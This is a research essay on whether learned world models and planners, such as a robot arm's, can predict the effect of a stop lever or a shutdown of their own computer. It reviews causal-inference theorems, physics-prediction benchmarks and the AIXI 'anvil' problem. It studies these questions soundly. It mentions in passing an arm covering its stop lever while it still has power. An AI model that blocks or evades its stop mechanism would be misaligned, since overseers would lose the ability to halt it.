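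*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) gives a framework for planning under this sort of doubt. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the planner must infer the state from incomplete observations. In this framework, the planner keeps a joint belief about the state and about which version of the environment it is in. The versions differ by interventions on a causal model, so "lever connected" and "lever not connected" would be two versions. The value of the best plan is still a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief, as in ordinary POMDPs, so a standard family of planning methods still works. The framework lets a planner act sensibly on the 83% estimate but does not supply that estimate.

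The quickest way to find out whether the lever halts the arm is to lower it once and watch. If the arm normally moves whenever it gets a command, one observation is nearly enough to decide between the two hypotheses. But if the arm lowers the lever itself and the lever does halt it, the arm can't finish its task.

### Seeing a lowered lever and lowering it

Even a log that contains lowered levers may not show whether lowering the lever stops the arm. Suppose a technician lowers the lever at the end of every shift, after the software has stopped sending commands. The log then has thousands of rows with the lever down and the arm at rest, and these rows are equally likely whether the lever cuts the power or has no wires attached. The planner needs to predict what happens when the lever goes down in the middle of a shift, while the software is still sending commands.

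Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove how general this gap is. They describe a system as a structural causal model, a set of functions that each compute one variable from some of the others and from hidden background factors. Questions about the system fall into three levels, from lowest to highest: what one variable indicates about another (association), what would happen if someone set a variable to a given value (intervention), and what would have happened if things had gone differently (counterfactuals). Their causal hierarchy theorem states that complete knowledge at a lower level almost never fixes all the answers at a higher one. "Almost never" means that a causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention there are no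 exceptions, because for every causal model there is another that produces identical observations but gives a different result for some intervention.

They illustrate the problem with a treatment *X* and a recovery *Y*, each either 0 or 1. In the first model, one coin flip decides *X* and a second, independent flip decides *Y*. The second model uses the same two coins, U₁ and U₂, but a patient gets the treatment exactly when the coins match. The patient recovers if U₁ = 1, or if U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1 and the patient is treated. Without intervention, the second route to recovery never occurs, because patients with unequal coins get no treatment. Both models therefore produce each combination of *X* and *Y* a quarter of the time. If someone treats every patient, half recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

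The theorem assumes complete knowledge of the associations. With the bracket in place, the planner has less information than that, because the arm's log doesn't contain the association between a lowered lever and a still arm.

Partial knowledge of the causal structure often allows conclusions about interventions from observations alone, so Bareinboim and colleagues caution against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. The planner also sets its own commands rather than only observing, so the robot's log can contain real experiments on what commands do. But the log contains no experiments on the lever unless something moves the lever for reasons unrelated to the arm's work. A weak spring on a shaking bench is a good source of such movements. A technician who lowers the lever only when the arm has finished, or is already misbehaving, produces much less informative data. A model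 may therefore learn more about a stop mechanism from accidental lever movements than from a technician's competent use of it.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Another approach to the evidence problem is to ask what an agent must represent if it already copes well with new situations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that make good decisions when told how their environment has changed. The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as pinning the lever down, and random mixtures of these interventions. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The paper proves that, for almost all such decision tasks, if an agent has zero regret under all these changes, its policies are enough to reconstruct the full causal graph, with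 its probabilities, of everything that influences the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstructed graph is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links.

This applies to an agent whose only job is to predict whether the arm will move. Lowering the lever, opening the relay by hand and disconnecting the motor are local interventions. An agent that predicts correctly after each of them, and after mixtures of them, must represent the whole chain from lever to motor. The shortcut x' = x + L·u would fail if someone opened the relay while the lever was still up.

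The proof assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect its utility by changing the environment. This assumption holds for a predictor, but not for a planner that moves an arm. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions do change their environment, and gives a robot in an industrial plant as an example.

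Neither result implies that the arm will learn what its lever does, because both assume an agent that already copes with the changes. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data fails to identify, and so cannot generalise in this way. With the bracket on, the arm's data does not identify what the lever does, so no training method that uses only the arm's log can guarantee good decisions once the bracket comes off. A method whose prior happens to be right might still handle this lever correctly.

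The result also depends on which decisions one tests. Once the lever is down, no command produces any reward, so even an arm that has learned nothing about the lever has zero regret. Information about the lever improves a decision only while the arm still has power, for instance when it could cover the lever.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace new environments with new goals. Their agents receive instructions such as "reach this state, then that one", with up to *n* subgoals in a row, and succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that one can extract from the agent's policy an estimate P̂ of each transition probability *P*, with

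|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Because these planners already have a learned world model, the bound is interesting here for how accurate it requires that model to be.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with constant rules, which the agent observes completely and in which it can reach every state from every other state through some sequence of actions. A permanent halt violates the last assumption, because no command can restart the arm. A relay in a closed cabinet violates the assumption of complete observation, because the agent can't see it. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the lever in the running example. It applies to a pause if the relay is visible and the lever sometimes springs back up while the arm waits.

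Suppose an agent facing such a pause has δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 20 subgoals. If the lever falls with probability 0.05 per step, the bound allows an error of about 0.075, so the extracted model could give the fall a probability of zero. Ruling that out requires goals with 44 subgoals, or more than 2,200 if the lever falls once in a thousand steps. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that an imperfect agent may never need to learn some rare transitions. The bound is much stricter about the effect of a lowered lever. If a lowered lever always stops the arm, *P* is 0 or 1 and the allowed error is zero. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem by modeling the effect of a lowered lever exactly, even if it never expects the lever to fall.

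Agents that perform worse may still have good models. Richens and colleagues trained agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Although these agents failed completely at some goals, the researchers could still extract fairly accurate models from them, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. However, they also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

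Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and show that handling new goals requires strictly less causal knowledge than handling new environments. Suppose the arm's cabinet has an indicator lamp that goes dark whenever the lever goes down. As long as the two always change together, a model can predict every transition without representing which causes the other. When the bulb burns out, that model may predict a halt that doesn't happen. The burned-out bulb changes the environment, and success at any number of goals in the old environment would not have prepared the agent for that change.

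### What a planner can leave out

The agents in these theorems are good at many things. A planner with a single job can get by with far less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model needs to be right only about the calculations that the planner will perform with it. The basic calculation is the Bellman update,

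T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ·v(s')],

where policy π picks the action *a*, the model supplies *s'*, and *v* assigns a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if their updates agree for every policy and every function in the sets.

If the arm's job were to hold a lamp steady, for a reward of 1 per step, and its brakes locked when the power failed, the lever could go down a hundred times in training without reducing the reward. If the planner considers only policies that hold the arm still, a model without the lever is value equivalent to a perfect one. The omission would become apparent only when someone gave the arm a different job. In the parts-placing task with the bracket, the model can omit the lever for another reason. The definition of value equivalence covers all states, including those with a lowered lever, but training can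 compare updates only on states that occur in the data.

Adding policies and functions narrows the choice of models until only the true one remains, though this can be slow. Grimm and colleagues bound the number of free dimensions in the transition probabilities by |S|(|S||A| − mk) for |S| states, |A| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions. With 100 states, 4 actions and 4 policies that between them try every action everywhere, agreement on 50 functions can leave 20,000 free dimensions. Determining the model fully takes 100 functions. Value equivalence therefore doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, because an agent that must achieve many different goals needs a model that is right for many value functions, and such a model can omit little.

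Designers have a practical reason to accept the omissions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that conventional training may spend effort on irrelevant aspects of the environment. In a few small test problems where Grimm and colleagues limited model size, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible. Grimm and colleagues count MuZero as an application of their principle. V-JEPA 2's predictor, by contrast, learned from pictures without any reward, so its training did not favor leaving out a lever because it was irrelevant to a task.

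### How far physics alone could go

A planner that has learned only low-level physics must infer what an unfamiliar lever does from general laws. People have long argued about how much a perfect reasoner could infer from little data, such as a video of a falling apple. In Yudkowsky's (2008) story *That Alien Message*, humanity receives a few images from another universe, ten years apart, and works out much of that universe's physics from them. He concludes that people badly underestimate how much information a little data contains. He claims that a superintelligence using Bayes' rule and watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still rank Newtonian mechanics higher.

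titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. He grants that a few frames could reveal a lot, such as the existence of solid objects in three dimensions and, soon afterwards, constant acceleration. After that, more frames of the same fall add very little. The frames show that the apple accelerates, and many theories predict that it will. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might push or pull on everything equally, or objects might simply accelerate when nothing holds them. Newton's theory requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a preference for simple explanations counts against it.

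Watching two apples wouldn't reveal that they attract each other. By titotal's calculation, two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. Henry Cavendish had to build equipment that shut out disturbances to measure the attraction between masses. In titotal's view, no amount of intelligence replaces an experiment that isolates the right variable. He adds that the two images in his post, of an apple and some grass, were computer graphics made without any gravitational theory in the code, so nobody could have deduced general relativity from them.

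Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by a hypothesis "under consideration". Yudkowsky's sentence can mean only that the superintelligence would think of general relativity. titotal acknowledges other readings, but argues against the claim that the superintelligence would find the theory fairly likely. In the lever case, a planner that has learned how switches and motors work could easily include "this lever cuts the arm's power" among the possibilities, but assigning that hypothesis a probability is harder.

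Yudkowsky accepts that data provides no information about a quantity with which it has zero correlation across the worlds one considers possible. In the case of the bracket, if the recordings look the same whether or not the lever is connected, even a perfect reasoner learns nothing about the connection from them. A preference for simplicity might even mislead the reasoner, since "the lever does nothing" is the shorter description of an arm that has always moved.

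Yudkowsky's optimism is better founded when the picture contains more than a lever. A visible cable from the lever's base to the arm, or a pair of metal contacts that would separate if the lever went down, correlates with the wiring. Bareinboim and colleagues note that where the mechanisms are fully known, as they can be in Newtonian physics, one can compute the effect of any intervention by simulating it. A planner with good low-level physics could do roughly that for an open relay with visible wires, and predict a halt without ever having seen one. If the wires are hidden in a closed box, knowing the physics isn't enough to determine whether they lead to the arm's motors or to a lamp. The planner then needs other levers to compare this one with, or a recording of what happens when this one goes down.

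## How far current physical world models extrapolate to unfamiliar mechanisms

A planner needs to know a fair amount of physics to work out from visible wires what an open relay does. Recent experiments suggest that current world models have learned less physics than their robot demonstrations might imply, although they do better when a new situation only recombines familiar events. None of these experiments includes a mechanism that cuts off the machine whose actions the model receives as input, and there appears to be no published test of whether a learned physical model can predict such a cutoff.

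### Possible and impossible events

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of computer-generated videos that test four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path, and a brick lies in its way in two of the videos. The ball can roll straight on only if the brick is absent, and can change direction only if the brick is there. A model therefore can't tell which videos are possible from the ball's motion alone.

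The newest results on this benchmark come from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal representation to find out what information it contains. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that probes on a large version of V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible events with about 58% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on the same model identified which of four visual appearances a video had with about 98% accuracy, although the paper warns that the two scores are not on a common scale. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested probes on video generators and on encoders such as V-JEPA 2, and every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

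A planner needs good predictions, and a representation can contain information that the predictor doesn't use. Bordes and colleagues tested predictions directly, using a method from infant psychology. They used pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured a model's "surprise" at each by its prediction error, which should be larger for the impossible video. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, including on the older and visually simpler IntPhys benchmark.

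| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The main-set scores are somewhat inflated because Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most models and reported the best. They ran the held-out set only once. V-JEPA 2's score there corresponds to 97 correct pairs out of 172. Guessing would get 86 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

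V-JEPA's score fell from 98% to about 54% on the newer IntPhys 2 videos, which test the same kind of principle but with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. This drop suggests that a model may not recognise how a lever works in a new workshop. Because something is out of sight for a while in every IntPhys 2 event, the scores are most relevant to a relay in a closed cabinet or a lever that has left the picture, and less relevant to a lever and wires in plain view.

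Cruder violations do raise models' surprise scores. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports an increase in all three simulated environments tested when an object suddenly jumped to a random place. But *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most evaluations average the prediction error over large parts of the picture or long stretches of time, so a high score may come from something in the scene other than the violation. Other benchmarks, such as Physics-IQ, measure trajectories and physical quantities, according to *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026).

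### Predicting what an action does

These videos involve no commands, so a model could do well on them and still be useless for planning. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that take actions as input. They built eight simulated environments with more than 15,000 trajectories and trained a separate video model from scratch for each one. Each model receives one image and a sequence of actions, and generates the video that should follow. Each environment also has a test set in which one physical feature differs from training.

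The errors below are mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, over the pixels that changed during the recording. They are not comparable across rows because the scenes differ so much.

| Environment | What differs in the test | Error on familiar cases | Error on changed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push Cube | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Stack Cube | Target position | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Pour Water | Water level | 11.8 | 14.2 |
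| Reacher (two-link arm) | Goal region | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Push Sand | Number of particles | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Cloth Move | Cloth size | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Robot Arm (seven joints) | Wider workspace | 13.5 | 53.8 |
| Push Rope | Rope length | 2.6 | 12.9 |

The robot arm is the most relevant case. Its prediction error quadrupled when it reached into a larger area, even though its body and physics stayed the same. With a rope of a different length, the error rose almost fivefold. Even in the easier environments, cubes sometimes vanished from the predicted video, as did part of the water. Xue and colleagues conclude that the model still relies partly on visual regularities and has not fully learned the physics.

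Their error measure would miss the mistake that matters most for a halt, which is predicting that the arm keeps working after a complete cutoff. Nothing in the real recording moves after the cutoff, so there are hardly any changed pixels to count, and the model would get almost no penalty. The ordinary error over all pixels, which they also report, would catch the mistake.

Two other 2026 papers vary the physics along known dimensions. *OneWorld* holds out intermediate values of two physical factors, which produces four unseen combinations for pushing a cube or a rope and nine for pouring water. *Semigroup-JEPA* tests values both between and beyond those in training. A power cutoff can be seen as an extreme case of going beyond the training values. If an arm's motor strength had varied between 60% and 100% in training, a cutoff would be an extrapolation to 0%. The model would still have to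 connect that value with the lever, which tests of this kind do not examine.

Results on real robots look more favourable. Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2's planner on robot arms in two laboratories that were absent from its training recordings, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The planner moved the gripper to the goal position in every trial. Averaged over the laboratories, it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates recorded behaviour without planning, grasped the cup in 15% of trials and the box in none, and it picked up and placed the cup in 15% and the box in 10%. The pick-and-place tasks included two photographs of intermediate stages as well as one of the final state, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those for grasping alone. Mur-Labadia, Muckley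 and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, report a further 20-point improvement in grasping with the model's successor.

Both new laboratories used a Franka Panda, the same type of arm as in the training data. Assran and colleagues also limited each planned movement to about 13 cm, because the training data contained few larger ones, and tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well. If the robot's base is out of view, the model has to infer how directions in the picture correspond to directions of movement. Even in a simple reaching task, the planner's score was best at about half the movement needed to reach the goal, so the model seems to have overestimated how far that action would take the arm.

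Data preparation may also have removed some examples of halts. Assran and colleagues discarded every robot video shorter than four seconds, which would have included any recording that ended that early because an operator stopped the arm. The internet videos used in the first stage of training include a large collection of tutorials. These presumably show many drills and kitchen machines stopping when someone presses a switch, but they don't include robot commands.

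### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict very accurately without having learned the mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions in ten million simulated solar systems. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

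They then looked at how the model extrapolates when it learns a new task from a little data. They trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The predicted forces were poor. An automated search for a formula that fitted them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

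F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which the distance does not appear at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same search to Newton's law.

They found something similar in the board game Othello. After further training to output the board position, models often got the position wrong but the legal moves right. The models had apparently kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, but did not distinguish between positions that allow the same moves. This looks like value equivalence arising from prediction alone. A model could similarly fail to distinguish a connected lever from a disconnected one, as long as the arm behaves identically in both cases.

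In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from growing over a long rollout. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

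When the network saw 100 past positions, probes could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from it almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). When it saw only two, the probes scored about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough in principle, because Newton's equation needs only the current and previous positions. But the network with the longer history made more accurate long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who selected for the lowest prediction error would therefore have chosen the network that continues a fitted curve.

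Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would cope much better with situations unlike its training data. Their probes show only that the network encodes forces, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how a network extrapolates.

A model that predicts by extending recent motion will miss a halt. If an arm has been swinging steadily towards a tray, the model will predict that it gets there, whatever the lever does. A model that computes each step from the current lever position and command has a better chance of predicting the halt. Using a shorter history doesn't always help, though. If the lever goes down and a box then hides it for two frames, a model that uses only the last two frames has no input showing that the lever is down.

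### New combinations of familiar events

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, before either of these papers, found a sharp difference between how video generators handle new values and new combinations. The researchers trained the generators on a two-dimensional simulator with simple shapes. In one task, the model had to continue a video of a ball moving at constant speed from the first three frames. For speeds within the training range, going from a small model trained on 30,000 videos to a larger one trained on 3 million reduced the error in the ball's speed from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the 0.010 measured on the true videos. For speeds outside that range, more data and larger models did not help.

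The model handled gaps inside the training range better, provided they were not too wide. In collisions between two balls, it did well on missing combinations of speeds if the training data surrounded them, and badly if they lay beyond it. Outside the range, it failed even on motion at constant speed, one of the simplest physical laws. A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. When the training data also contained mirrored videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction just after the given frames, perhaps because the closest training example was a mirrored video.

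The researchers concluded that the model imitates similar training cases. They found that colour mattered most in determining which cases it treated as similar, followed by size, speed and then shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, for example, the model turned a blue ball into a blue square. A model of this kind might therefore wrongly expect a new red lever to behave like some other red object, even if the lever has the same shape and wiring as a grey one it knows.

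Kang and colleagues got a more encouraging result with scenes of several objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as bars and jars, which gives 70 possible combinations. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 combinations and tested them on 10 held-out ones. People then judged how many of the generated videos looked physically wrong.

| Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
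|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The benefit came more from the variety of the training data than from the amount, although model size also mattered. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced abnormal videos for 24% of the new combinations.

Models could also combine events they had only seen separately into a sequence. In one experiment, half the videos showed two balls colliding and the other half showed a red ball bouncing off a wall. Given two balls that would collide near a wall, the model correctly predicted the collision and then the blue ball's rebound from the wall. Predicting a halt from separately learned links requires a similar step, from the lever opening the relay to the arm stopping. This experiment is the best evidence that a current model might be able to make that prediction.

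One reason for caution is that a collision and a rebound are both visible contacts between moving objects, while a relay acts on a motor through a wire in which nothing seems to move. Another is that small visual details can decide the outcome. Kang and colleagues found that when a ball and a gap differed in width by about a pixel, the model produced plausible videos with the wrong result. The same problem may arise when a camera views two relay contacts a millimetre apart.

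### Learning which switch controls which light

Switches have received much less attention. In an early experiment, Nair and colleagues gave an agent a set of light switches with unknown wiring (*Causal Induction from Visual Observations for Goal Directed Tasks*, 2019). The agent saw only small, noisy images in which the glow of different lights overlapped. It had to infer a graph of which switch controlled which light and use it to produce a requested pattern of lights. The researchers tested the agent on wirings it had not seen in training.

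*Causal Structure Learning* (2020), which used the same set-up, lists three kinds of wiring: each switch controls one light, one switch controls several lights, or several switches control the same light. Nair and colleagues also included a "masterswitch" setting, in which the graph has one additional edge per switch. The name suggests that the other switches depend on one master switch. If so, this setting would be the closest parallel here to a lever that decides whether commands have any effect.

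An agent in this task can experiment safely. With five switches wired one to one to five lights, there are 120 possible wirings, and four flips are enough to identify the right one. A wrong flip uses up one step, and none of the switches affects the agent's ability to flip the rest. The task therefore does not test what an agent can infer about a switch it cannot safely try.

### Adapting to a disabled leg

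Research on damaged robots comes closer to the effect of a cutoff. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that inferred the structure of its own body by moving and comparing the results with several candidate self-models. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model and used it to find a new way of walking.

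Later self-models from Lipson's group learn from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict which points in space a robot arm occupies for any setting of its joints. A mismatch between the predicted and observed shapes can reveal damage. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025) extended the approach to learning a body's shape and movement from short videos.

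In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2019) trained a planner's world model so that a small update on the last few moments of experience would make it accurate for the current situation. In simulation, they disabled a different joint or leg from one training run to the next, then tested the planner after disabling one that had always worked during training. They also used the method on a small legged robot that had lost a leg. The updated model predicts what the remaining legs can do, and the planner uses them to walk.

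All these methods recognise lost control after it has happened. How quickly this works can be estimated for the arm with the lever. Suppose the planner can't see the lever, the power fails with probability 0.05 per step, and a working arm ignores 1% of commands for unrelated reasons. If the arm does not move after a command, the probability that the power has failed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 84%.

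After a second command produces no movement, it is about 99.8%, but by then the arm can no longer cover the lever. Unlike a robot with one dead leg, which can still use its other legs, an arm without power has no way to adapt.

Recognising a cutoff and predicting one are nevertheless connected. A model trained with many disabled joints has learned that commands can stop having an effect, and what a limp or motionless limb looks like afterwards. It still lacks the earlier part of the causal chain, from the lever to the motors. In Nagabandi and colleagues' simulations, no visible object caused the failures, so the model could not have learned from the scene to expect a failure.

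### A test of control authority

A direct test of prediction would measure control authority in the model's rollouts. Show the model a picture of the arm with the lever in position *L*, and let ŝ(L, u) be the state it predicts after the arm receives the command *u* for a few steps. For two opposite commands, such as "left" and "right", compute

D(L) = ‖ŝ(L, u₁) − ŝ(L, u₂)‖,

and then the predicted loss of control,

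A = 1 − D(down) / D(up).

If the model predicts that the arm moves 10 cm either way while the lever is up, D(up) is 20 cm. If it predicts a complete halt with the lever down, D(down) is 0 and A is 1. If it predicts that the lever makes no difference, D(down) is also 20 cm and A is 0.

The lever must never have moved in the training data. A low D(down) could then have an uninteresting cause, since a lowered lever is an unfamiliar sight and predictions may simply get worse in unfamiliar scenes. The test therefore needs a dummy lever, similar in appearance but with a cable that visibly ends before it reaches the arm. The results would be read as follows:

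| *A* for the real lever | *A* for the dummy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 0 | The model uses the visible wiring |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | It expects any lowered lever to stop the arm, or the unfamiliar picture disrupts its predictions |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | It does not connect the lever with the motors |

The wiring has to be visible, since otherwise no model could tell the two levers apart.

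The experimenter must also check that D(up) matches how far the real arm moves, to rule out a model that ignores commands. The predicted arm should stand still when the lever is down, because two rollouts in which the arm vanishes, like some of Xue and colleagues' cubes, would also coincide. If the model generates random samples, the experimenter should run the same command twice to measure how much of the difference is noise. The starting pictures must come from before any command has failed, or the model could recognise the cutoff from the failure, as a damaged robot does.

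Intermediate values of *A* depend on the model's training loss as well as its uncertainty. Suppose a model gives an 83% probability to the lever cutting the power. If it was trained on squared error, its best single prediction is the average of the possible outcomes, so the arm appears to move 1.7 cm instead of 10 cm, and *A* is 0.83. With absolute error, which V-JEPA 2 was trained on, the best prediction is the median. In the ideal case, that model would show a motionless arm as soon as the probability passed 50%, and *A* would jump from 0 to 1. The same uncertainty could therefore look like partial knowledge in one model and full knowledge in another.

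V-JEPA 2 would be a poor subject because the test needs a model that takes commands as input, and V-JEPA 2's actions are measured movements. Xue and colleagues' two-link arm would be a convenient starting point. Its actions are joint torques, which a simulator can switch off when a lever goes down.

A simulator would also allow a more informative experiment than a single pass-or-fail test. The same model could be trained on video of the arm, with its lever always up, and of 0, 6, 30 or 60 other machines, each with its own working switch. If variety helps with levers as it did with object combinations in Kang and colleagues' scenes, *A* for the real lever should rise with the number of different machines, even if the total amount of video stays the same. Testing the dummy lever would show whether the model had learned to follow the wires or only that lowered levers stop things.

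## Whether the planner needs a model of itself

In the control-authority test, an arm loses power while its planner keeps running. Suppose the bench also has a second lever, which cuts power to the cabinet holding the planner's computer. Either lever ends the work, but the second lever's effect is harder for the planner to predict.

For the first lever, the planner only has to represent that its commands no longer move the arm. It has already learned from its log which body responds to its commands, so it needs no information about where the commands come from. Even the robot self-models from Lipson's group describe a body, not the computer that controls it.

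The second lever causes a computation halt. Write *K* = 1 while the computer has power and 0 otherwise. With *M* for the motors' power, as before,

x' = x + K·M·u.

A world model can easily lack *K*, because it takes the command *u* as an input. In each rollout, the planner fills in a command for every future step, including the steps after the cabinet has gone dark. A model without *K* may predict the dark cabinet perfectly and still predict that the arm will keep placing parts, because it does not link the computer, a physical object, to the planner's future choices.

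If each lever independently goes down with probability 0.05 per step, both stay up with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and the true expected number of parts over 20 steps is about 8.1. A planner that represents only the motor lever predicts 12.2.

The planner's own log can't supply the link, since logging stops when the computer does, but recordings of other arms could. If an overhead camera had filmed ten similar arms, each stopping when its cabinet lost power, a model might learn that pattern. It would then treat the cabinet as one more part of the drive, like the relay, and the planner would expect 8.1 parts without representing that it runs inside the cabinet.

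This shortcut fails in two cases. If engineers move the planner to another machine, what happens to the old cabinet no longer affects it. If a backup program takes over the arm when the cabinet fails, the arm keeps working, but the planner no longer controls it. Only a model that connects the planner's choices to the computer that produces them will get both cases right.

### AIXI and the anvil

Most of the theory about this connection concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program can generate. Each environment ν starts with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is here the length of the shortest program for ν, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, predicts the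 next percept with the mixture

ξ(e | history, a) = sum over ν of w(ν) × ν(e | history, a),

and takes the action that leads to the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful here because it cannot fail from a lack of processing power or from its designers' omission of a computable law of physics. But its hypotheses have the same form as a planner's world model, in which actions are inputs from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

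Critics ask what AIXI would do if it ran on a physical machine and could hold an anvil above that machine. Rob Bensinger presents their argument, on behalf of himself and Yudkowsky, in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI. AIXI is uncomputable and its hypotheses are computable, so no hypothesis can contain AIXI or represent its future choices as depending on a particular machine. A computable version called AIXItl has the same limitation, because it considers only programs smaller than itself. Either agent could learn a great deal about the machine's circuits and still expect percepts to continue after the anvil lands, so it might drop the anvil to find out what happens.

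Xia suggests adding programs that can end the sequence of percepts. Rob replies that these programs would hardly ever get the most weight. For any program that reproduces the history so far and then stops, there is a shorter one that reproduces the same history and continues, because stopping takes an extra rule that no past percept supports. He grants that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, an endless run of zeros is a natural prediction, but the experiences that lead up to a cliff edge rarely form such a regular countdown. As with the bracketed lever, the data fit both kinds of program, so the prediction depends on the prior, and AIXI's prior gives more weight to shorter programs.

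Xia also proposes lowering AIXI's reward whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. Rob objects that AIXI would then learn only what the programmers consider deadly, and would expect no punishment for a danger they had overlooked. Small punishments would also not rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.

In the part of the dialogue most relevant to halts, Xia says it should be easy to give AIXI evidence that its actions are useless when its motor is dead. Rob does not really dispute this, but he answers that AIXI might still expect to affect the world by some other route once its body is gone, since its hypotheses do not tie its choices to the machine. The anvil argument therefore applies mainly to the computation halt and has little bearing on the actuator cutoff.

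### What AIXI's defenders reply

People who have discussed the anvil problem with Hutter say he does not expect it to matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own hand when it writes. It can use such observations to build a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its choices.

Other AIXI specialists argue that any learner, including a child, may do something fatal before finding out that it is fatal, whether or not it knows how its own mind works. They add that AIXI does not need to predict an ending as such, because an ordinary computable hypothesis, such as "the camera shows black and the reward stays at zero", can lead to the same decisions.

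The first point is true but incomplete, because people avoid many fatal actions that they have never tried. Bensinger says this is because he can watch others die and draw conclusions about a class of agents that includes him, while AIXI cannot put itself in such a class. Learned world models may have less trouble with this than AIXI does. RoboJEPA, for example, was trained on many kinds of robot, so what it learned from one arm can carry over to another without the planner having to recognise itself as one of them. The recordings would still have to show what happened after the other machines stopped.

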